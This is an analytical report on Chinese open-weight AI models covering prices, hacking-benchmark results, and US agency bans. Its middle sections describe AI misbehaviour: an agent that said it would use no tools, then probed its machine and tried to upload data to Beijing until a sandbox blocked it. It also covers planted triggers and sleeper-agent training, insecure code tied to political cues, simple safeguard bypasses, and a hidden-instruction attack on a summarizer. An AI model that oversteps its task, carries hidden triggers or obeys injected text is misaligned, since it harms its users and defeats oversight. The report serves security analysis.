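In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 the result had mostly reversed. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

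CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither did significantly worse on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. Its ability score, 749, is close enough to V4 Pro's 800 that the difference could be due to chance. CAISI then added up the cost of running each model on the tasks that both solved. It left out PortBench, because CAISI's method could not yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because the run with GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems.

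Which model is cheaper depends on the job, because developers charge different rates for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). They charge much less for "cached" input, which the model has already processed and the service has stored. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 respectively. Three hypothetical jobs show how the mix of input and output affects the total price.

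| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a long report | 100,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $0.18 | $0.08 |
| Reason through a hard mathematics problem | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Edit a program, rereading the same files many times | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | $0.42 | $0.68 |

Without caching, the two models cost the same when the input is about as long as the output. An office that mostly needs summaries would pay more than twice as much for V4 Pro, while a programmer running an agent all day would pay over a third less. The table assumes that both models write the same number of tokens. In practice, one may reason longer before answering, which is why CAISI compared the cost of finished tasks.

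The choice of American model affects the price comparison even more than the mix of tokens does. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had about the same hacking skill in its tests. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These ratios exaggerate how expensive American models are in general, because Opus is a premium product. GPT-5.4 mini, which is much cheaper than Opus, scored 32 percent on CAISI's hacking puzzles, the same as V4 Pro.

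These are all the developers' own prices. An American office that avoided DeepSeek's service because of where the data goes would have to pay an American host or run the model on its own processors, and CAISI did not measure either cost. The prices also change quickly. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of V4 Pro cost $1.19. Even at the lowest rate in CAISI's list from May, the same number would have cost $1.45, so DeepSeek had presumably lowered its prices again.

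### Hacking skill: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's newer hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 milestones start with steps such as reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later ones include reading and writing memory at will, and the last is running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target. The score is the share of all milestones reached.

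In July 2026 CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 percent, all with their outside filters switched off. On CAISI's separate scale for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, using a different set of tasks. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for specialists with over ten years of experience. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, although AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. Overall, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for the two leading open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

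The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, 2026. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, slightly more than CAISI had reported for it a few days before. In 41 tries, K3 never reached the last stage, which requires an exploit that can run the attacker's code, while the best American models reached it in 20 of 41 on average. K3's score therefore reflects partial progress on many flaws.

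UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven.

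The institutes' main conclusion was that K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. They also wrote that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Both of the institutes' statements are accurate. The average of 17 steps is a sensible figure for comparing national industries, but the one completed attack matters more to a company with a badly defended network, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI put the cost of one such attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46. Even if K3 costs several times as much to run, an ordinary criminal could afford ten attempts.

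Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulation is easier than a real break-in because it has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a route existed.

K3's score on the combined hacking scale is shakier still, because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

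### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, three weeks after the joint assessment. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use.

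*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports Z.ai's own ExploitBench results of 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. The last two figures agree with those of the British and American institutes, so Z.ai probably measured in much the same way. If it did, an open-weight model had come close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though CAISI's July setup gave slightly lower scores, so the real gap may be a little larger. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, which scored 78 percent.

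On September 17, CAISI published an assessment of hacking skill that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This is probably the NIST judgment that the House Homeland Security Committee cited in November. Anthropic published its own analysis on September 29. That paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), is apparently the source of the House committees' statement that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

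Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards, and these worked in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this contrast because it sells a competing closed model and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But its finding about GLM-5.3's ability fits Z.ai's own numbers, and Z.ai had said much the same when it delayed the weights. The Anthropic team added that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders.

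Z.ai disputes the need for restricted access. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, not only the customers of a few closed companies. Z.ai described several protections, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring do not come with the downloaded weights, so Z.ai's account contradicts Anthropic's complaint about weak safeguards less than it seems to.

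Two further tests came out in late October. Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a more immediate concern for an office that uses it. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 give about the same ratio.

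The Kimi K3 test was right about K3, but it described the best Chinese model of one week in July, so the comfort officials took from it did not last. AISI had warned at about the same time that its estimate of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. One open-weight model appears to have come close on exploit development in less than five months.

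### Which figures bear on security?

Overall ability and price mostly describe a competitor. An office is no less safe because V4 Pro performs like an eight-month-old American model. Adoption figures also mostly describe a competitor. CAISI listed among its key findings that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. This is useful to anyone following the market and mildly reassuring to anyone worried about how far a fault in Kimi could spread.

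Hacking skill does bear on security. A bank under attack by someone using GLM-5.3 needs to know what the model can do unaided, what an attempt costs and whether any safeguard gets in the way. Knowing that an American model would have broken in more reliably doesn't help it. The joint assessment of K3 and Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 contain much of what the bank needs, but Lutnick and Sacks were drawn to the K3 results by the comparison with American models.

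The lag does have one security use. AISI treats it as the time defenders have to find and repair flaws using the best closed models before attackers can download something as capable. For this purpose, the lag should be measured from the first closed model with a given skill to the first open-weight model that matches it, wherever their developers are. AISI measures it this way, while CAISI plots American models against Chinese ones. The two methods give similar answers at present because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. If an American company released an open-weight model better than GLM-5.3, defenders would have less time, but the American lead on CAISI's chart would not change.

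Some of CAISI's findings favor Chinese models, but they are not equally good evidence that its testing is impartial. The price result for V4 Pro is fairly good evidence, because it reversed a finding that NIST had advertised the year before and doesn't help anyone who wants to sell American models. The same goes for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Findings that a Chinese model is highly capable are weaker evidence, because officials can use a high score to argue for restrictions or for funding American open-weight models, just as they can use a low score to boast.

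CAISI's procedures are better evidence. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the V4 Pro results, ran the Chinese models at the settings their developers recommend and gave GLM-5.2 the wording that raised its scores. AISI, using its own tasks, matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. These facts are hard to reconcile with rigged measurements. They do not show whether CAISI chooses what to measure on security grounds, because the White House told it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and let it decide which results to publish.

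## What risk remains when the weights run on one's own servers

A hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines does not send patients' records to the developer. It also avoids the faults in the developer's app and website, which don't come with the weights. Pearl and his colleagues at CSIS listed several such faults in DeepSeek's case. The login page contained code linked to China Mobile, which the United States had banned over its military ties. A security firm also found weak encryption and undisclosed data transmissions to Chinese state-linked entities.

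The model's habits do come with the weights, and they can cause harm in three ways.

| Risk | How it gets into the weights | What a self-hosting user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weakness | The developer did too little safety training | Test the model, add filters, limit what an agent may do |
| Slanted behavior | Political training changes how the model treats some subjects or people | Compare answers with the names changed, retrain the model |
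| Planted trigger | Someone deliberately trains the model to misbehave when it meets a certain cue | Limit the model's network access and permissions, since tests may miss the cue |

Ordinary security weaknesses are the best documented of these risks. CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, so its hijacking results apply directly to anyone who hosts them. DeepSeek's early models did poorly in those tests, and GLM-5.2 did well.

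### Less secure code for Tibet

The best-known evidence of harmful slant comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. They gave R1 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. A standing instruction told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers varied the end of this instruction by adding a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", though none of these details mattered to the task. They tested 121 versions of the instruction, with five attempts at each task per version, and collected 30,250 answers.

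A second language model scored the security of each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no additions to the instruction, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. That is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, a relative increase of 43 percent, though CrowdStrike described it as almost 50 percent.

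Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means that 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance might produce a gap of that size once in a few dozen comparisons, and CrowdStrike made 120. But mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, and chance is unlikely to explain why the effect appeared on subjects that Beijing censors. The scoring is a bigger uncertainty. A CrowdStrike employee checked 85 of the answers and found that the scoring model had identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time, which is reasonably good. But the sample is too small to show whether the model was more likely to rate code as vulnerable because it mentioned Uyghurs.

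In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application and included several of the sensitive terms in the request. R1 produced a working application with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the application never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

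R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning before it refused.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested "emergent misalignment" as a possible explanation, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may then have made its code worse. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies was more suspicious in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). CrowdStrike's explanation fits the results better. A saboteur would want working programs with flaws that nobody notices, and would gain little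 from a model that refuses nearly half the requests from one target and writes somewhat worse code for another.

The slant can also spread to other models. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, and it often showed stronger biases than R1. CTGT, however, found that censorship did not carry over when it trained a model on DeepSeek's answers. A company therefore can't assume that an American base model or distillation has removed the problem.

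In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that sells tools for altering models, reported a similar effect in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that the model was 19 percent more likely to write a hackable app for an American defense contractor than for a Chinese one. This too is a relative figure, so if 20 in 100 apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable, about 24 in 100 apps for the American one would be. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets, and asking for secure code did not help.

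Hirundo then removed what it calls the model's "CCP alignment", and these gaps disappeared. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model produced working apps as often as the original. Hirundo stands to benefit from reporting both a problem and a fix, but it has published the altered weights, so others can check the result.

For most offices, the slant matters less than the baseline rate of vulnerable code. Nearly one in five of R1's programs was vulnerable even when the prompt contained no political words. An office that reviews all generated code for security flaws has to catch those anyway, and the same review should catch many of the additional flaws caused by the slant. An office that installs the code without reviewing it is at risk whoever its customers are. The slant matters most to the people it disadvantages, such as a Uyghur association that uses a coding tool without knowing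 which model it runs on.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

Weights cannot open a network connection themselves, but an agent program carries out the commands that a model writes, and a command can send a file abroad. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere described such a case in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* and disputed the "comforting idea" that data cannot leave the building if a company runs the weights itself.

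Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, blocked the upload. When Cohere ran the same request again, it got a normal detection rule.

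Users had downloaded the model more than three million times, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), and Alibaba had not commented by the next day. Many people suspected espionage. But companies train agents on practice tasks in thousands of simulated environments, and *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that if Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save them there by habit. A skeptic who reviewed Cohere's published records found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses and none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, according to *Cohere* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

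For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the Israeli security company Check Point restarted the model 64 times from the middle of the recorded command, just before the destination. The model wrote 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A model built for spying would presumably use a set destination. In the security newsletter AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) pointed out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that each replay began after the model had already started a command. The replays are therefore evidence against a fixed destination, but they can't show how often the model starts an upload that nobody requested.

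Cohere put that rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. It estimated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). A normal evaluation would probably miss the behavior. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 calls has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, and a tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

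Cohere sells its own models to governments and gains if officials distrust free Chinese ones. But its practical point holds even if the upload was an accident, because a confidential file would end up in Beijing either way. Zhang advised companies to treat an open model like any program downloaded from the internet. An office can prevent this kind of upload by denying the agent any network connection it does not need, which interferes little with a task such as writing a detection rule.

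### Planting a trigger and finding one

Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberately planted trigger in any released Chinese model. The Qwen upload and R1's insecure code come closest, but both have more likely explanations. The House committees received classified briefings, and the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner has a classified annex, so the government may have evidence that outsiders can't assess.

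Anthropic research that Fist cited to Congress showed that a trigger can be planted in a model. The model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Someone who retrains a downloaded model therefore can't be sure that the retraining removed a trigger, especially if they don't know what the trigger is.

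Newer work suggests that checking the training data may not be enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma) on lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model, told to answer only in German, wrote some of the lists, all for a user called Michael. These lists contained no German, and a Qwen model trained on them alone never answered in German. A Qwen model trained on these lists plus many ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. For the Gemma model, the figure was 98.7 percent.

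The paper's name comes from homeopathy, whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Here, dilution probably works by providing a contrast. If every example comes from Michael, nothing in the data shows whether the hidden pattern belongs to Michael or to lists of numbers in general. When ordinary lists are mixed in, the model can learn to connect the pattern with the name. A harmful trait behaved in much the same way. After training on a mix of clean examples and examples of cheating on tests, a Qwen model gave misaligned (broadly harmful) answers 15.7 percent of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 6.7 percent when the researchers had left out the clean examples. Without the trigger, it behaved about the same as before training.

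An inspector who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore pass it as harmless, even though it would create a trigger when combined with other data. This mostly concerns developers, because people who download weights seldom see the training data. For the same reason, a developer might create a trigger by accident. This could have happened to R1, whose political training presumably covered sensitive subjects alongside ordinary ones, but that is a guess.

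Someone other than the original developer or the Chinese state could plant a trigger. An outsider might slip poisoned examples into the data a developer collects, and this could happen to an American developer as easily as to a Chinese one. Anyone can also download a model, alter it and upload the result. Hugging Face has counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, according to Bot Mutiny. For an office that uses one of these, the last person to alter the weights may be a bigger worry than Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

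Detection works best when the tester can guess what to look for. CrowdStrike in effect searched for triggers by changing irrelevant words and comparing the results, and it found some because Beijing's sensitive subjects are well known. But a planted trigger could be any phrase, date or file name. A close guess sometimes helps. In the cheating experiment of Clarke and colleagues, an instruction that resembled the trigger brought out part of the bad behavior, though in the German experiment other names brought out none.

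A tester can also examine the model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple measurement of this activity could detect when models they had deliberately sabotaged themselves were about to misbehave. It is unclear whether the method would work on a trigger planted by someone trying to defeat it. No available method can certify that a large model has no trigger.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to "should not be used"

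The security argument against self-hosting a Chinese model usually runs like this:

1. A developer can train a hidden trigger into a model.
2. Nobody can examine the weights well enough to rule one out.
3. A trigger that went off in an important system could do serious damage.
4. Important systems should therefore not use Chinese models.

The evidence supports the first three statements, but the conclusion does not follow from them, because they are equally true of American models. Nobody can rule out a trigger in OpenAI's gpt-oss or Nvidia's Nemotron, and customers of closed models can inspect even less. On its own, the argument would exclude every large language model from important systems. Some people might accept that, but the US government does not, since it is buying such models.

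The argument applies specifically to Chinese models only if a Chinese developer is more likely than an American one to plant a trigger. The House chairmen assume this in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), where they write that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and call their makers "beholden".

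There are good reasons to think that a Chinese model is more likely than an American one to have been sabotaged by its developer. China is a strategic rival with an interest in access to American networks, and its companies must cooperate with its intelligence agencies. A Chinese company would have little hope of refusing a secret order to sabotage its product, whereas an American company could challenge one in court. The Chinese state already influences training, since its content rules have had measurable effects on R1 and other models. Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, is also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to companies that the government considers a security concern.

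The first argument against the premise is that handing over data is different from sabotaging a product. Chinese developers' legal duty to help the intelligence agencies shows that Beijing could order them to plant a trigger in a model, but there is no public evidence that it has done so. Their compliance with the content rules is weak evidence that they would carry out secret sabotage, because those rules are public and every Chinese chatbot must follow them.

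A public model is also poorly suited to an attack, because the developer can't choose who downloads it, Chinese companies use the same weights, and every copy would be lasting evidence of a hidden trigger. Discovery would ruin the export business that the House committees say Beijing is trying to build. An intelligence service also has simpler methods, such as emailing malicious instructions to an easily hijacked agent, which requires no help from the developer. These objections make a trigger less likely but still plausible, since one that responds only inside a particular American organization could stay hidden for years.

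The premise is therefore reasonable but unproven, and how much it should count depends on the use. An office could multiply the extra chance that a Chinese model contains a trigger that will go off in that use by the damage it would do, then compare the result with the cost of using another model. Suppose the extra chance is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration. If a model with no network connection summarizes planning documents and the worst outcome would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $100, which would hardly justify paying much more for an American model. If an agent can operate an electricity grid and the worst outcome would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million, and the extra cost of an American model would be small by comparison.

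For systems of the second kind, a government can defend avoiding Chinese weights even if it hasn't found a trigger, as long as it has a comparable alternative. The same reasoning gives much weaker support to a ban on an isolated copy that only summarizes documents. It would also apply to other governments deciding whether to use American weights, which they can't inspect any better than the US government can inspect Chinese ones.

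## What the government bans cover, and which risks they remove

American restrictions seldom distinguish between an AI agent that can operate an electricity grid and an isolated copy of a model that summarizes documents. Officials wrote the early restrictions in a hurry because of DeepSeek's app. Later restrictions covered more ways of running DeepSeek's models, although officials had little new evidence about the models themselves.

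### Bans on devices and networks

The narrowest restrictions cover one organization's phones, computers and networks. The Navy and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had restricted DeepSeek by the end of January 2025. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, banned it from government devices that year, as Farrell (2026) notes in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. Each agency decided for itself, according to Johnson (2026) in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so staff at an agency that imposed no restrictions could keep using the app.

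A network block like the Pentagon's stops the DeepSeek app from reaching the company's servers but has no effect on a downloaded copy of the model, which doesn't need to contact them. The Navy's instruction not to use DeepSeek in any capacity covers both the app and downloaded copies.

New York, Virginia and Tennessee were among the states that followed Texas in banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report on KSL. New York cited privacy and censorship concerns.

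Virginia's order of February 2025 has three parts, as set out in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). State employees may not download or use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices. Contractors may not do so on equipment the state owns or leases, and nobody may do so over the state's wireless networks. A visitor who asks DeepSeek for a recipe over the wifi in a state building therefore breaks the rule, although no state data is involved. A consultant who pastes a confidential state report into the app at home, on her own laptop, does not seem to break it, although the report goes to China. (Her contract may well forbid it.)

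The Virginia governor's reasons for the ban concern both the app and the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists unencrypted data transmission, a fault of the app, and weak resistance to jailbreaks and a failure to block harmful prompts, both faults of the model. The model's faults are a poor reason to keep DeepSeek from state employees, since they matter mainly when the user means harm.

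Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in early 2025 that would have covered other Chinese AI models too, though again only on state-issued devices.

### Action in Congress

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. A Senate bill with the same aim is fairly narrow. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it would ban the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write standards for removing them from agencies. An official could argue that the ban does not cover weights on an agency's own server, because they are neither an application nor a service, or a copy in an American cloud, because that is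 the cloud company's service rather than High Flyer's.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, restricts DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would go furthest, covering models from every foreign adversary. It was still a bill on October 19, 2026, when the House Select Committee on China published his statement on what the act would do "if passed". A month later, the House committees were still recommending such a ban.

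### The Homeland Security order

The executive branch used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to impose the broadest restriction in force on civilian agencies. After Homeland Security ordered agencies in 2017 to stop using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, Congress passed the law to set up a regular procedure for such decisions, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains.

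The procedure begins when someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend an exclusion or removal order to the official responsible for the affected part of the government. A supplier has few ways to contest an order, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

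Officials can use the law against suppliers from any country. The first public order under it was against Acronis, a cybersecurity company that PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as Swiss-based. The Director of National Intelligence barred the company indefinitely from intelligence agencies' contracts and from systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, and became public on September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

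Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order, number 2026-01, on July 24, 2026. (Johnson dates Mullin's letter to June 26, but Bot Mutiny and The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) both take July 24 from the signed order.) It requires federal civilian agencies to do two things:

- They must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. This includes taking the companies' products off lists of approved products and out of the online markets where agencies shop.
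- They must remove products already on their systems, including third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity until the removal is complete.

The order does not apply to the military or the intelligence agencies, because other officials decide for them. It also leaves out civilian agencies' national security systems and the systems they use for compartmented intelligence. Private businesses and individuals can keep using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted, although federal contractors face limits on what they may use for federal work.

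An agency could request an exception in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, decides on requests. Counted from July 24, the 60 days ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably received the order in July and could apply in time. But suppliers had no public notice, so an agency that learned only in October that one of its products contained a DeepSeek model had probably missed the deadline.

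Homeland Security kept the order unpublished for 87 days. The delay may have been routine. It looks suspicious because Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and announcing a ban in August could have soured the meeting, but the Acronis order also stayed unpublished for 69 days with no such meeting to explain it.

### The order's reasons

Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. He wrote that its servers are in China and that Chinese law gives cyber and intelligence authorities extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. Users who create an account give DeepSeek personal information, and it may also track their devices. Prompts from government staff or vendors could therefore give Beijing "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programs. Johnson points out that some of these worries about mass data collection could also apply to other Chinese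 models and to American ones.

One sentence concerns the models, which Mullin wrote "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The only research he cited for this claim is a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an analysis by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. A fault in the app is not evidence of a fault in weights on an agency's server. Weights are also unlikely to contain malware in the ordinary sense, because they are numbers and can't run by themselves, although the files that come with them can include program code.

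Bot Mutiny lists DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and the iPhone study among the sources in the order's footnotes. The Stochastic Parrot found neither of CAISI's two evaluations of DeepSeek there. The omission is strange, because CAISI's hijacking results from September 2025 were probably the government's best published evidence against the weights themselves. Citing them would have given Mullin a good reason to ban agents built on a self-hosted copy of R1, and a somewhat weaker reason to ban agents built on newer DeepSeek models.

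The council may have considered CAISI's work in private, since NIST has a seat on the council and the "affiliated evidence" that Homeland Security reviewed has not been published. But the published order is based on separate grounds, which are much the same as those officials gave for the device bans of early 2025.

There may be a practical reason for leaving test results out. DeepSeek could release a model that scores better on hijacking tests and then ask Homeland Security to lift the ban, but it would still be a Chinese company subject to Chinese law.

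### Getting the same summarizer in four ways

Suppose a civilian agency wants a program to summarize thousands of public comments on a proposed pesticide rule, together with its staff's confidential notes. It could get a DeepSeek model for this job in any of the four ways described at the start.

| How the agency gets the model | Where the documents go | Main risks | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
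| DeepSeek's app or API | DeepSeek's servers in China | Chinese authorities obtain the notes; faults in the app | Yes |
| An American cloud company's copy | The cloud company's servers | Distorted summaries; the cloud company's own security | Very probably |
| A copy on the agency's own server | They stay with the agency | Distorted summaries | Probably |
| Another company's product built on DeepSeek | Wherever the seller runs the model, possibly China | Any of the above, without the agency's knowledge | Yes, if anyone finds out |

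DeepSeek's app sends the staff's notes to China, and the agency can't get them back. Mullin's reasons fit this case very well. Removing the app removes the risk, at least for documents the agency has not yet sent.

Most of Mullin's reasons do not apply to a copy run by an American cloud company, because the notes need not reach DeepSeek. The order still seems to cover the service, because it is a third-party service that uses a DeepSeek model. The remaining risk is a bad summary. Someone could hide an instruction in a public comment, telling the model to describe all objections to the pesticide as minor. A summarizer with no other tools could not leak a file in response, but its summary might mislead the official who reads it. The agency can limit this risk by having staff check a sample of the comments, and it should do the same when it uses an American model.

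If the agency runs the weights itself, the notes stay in the building. It is less clear whether the order covers this copy. The Stochastic Parrot found that the order's six pages never use the word "weights" and that Homeland Security does not define "implementations". The ban on purchases has little effect here, since the agency can download the weights for free. But agencies have to remove DeepSeek products, and a model that DeepSeek made and published is one in the ordinary sense. A cautious lawyer would advise the agency to delete it. That would remove any small risk of a planted trigger, though Mullin gave little reason to think the model has one. The Dispute Index similarly notes that the order reaches beyond the DeepSeek-hosted services it discusses.

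The agency might also buy a summarizer from a software company that uses a DeepSeek model under a new name. If the company runs the model on American servers, the risks are like those of the cloud service. If it uses DeepSeek's own API because that is cheaper, the notes go to China, as they would with the app, without anyone at the agency knowing. The order forbids the product in both cases, but it prevents the harm only if someone discovers that the product uses a DeepSeek model.

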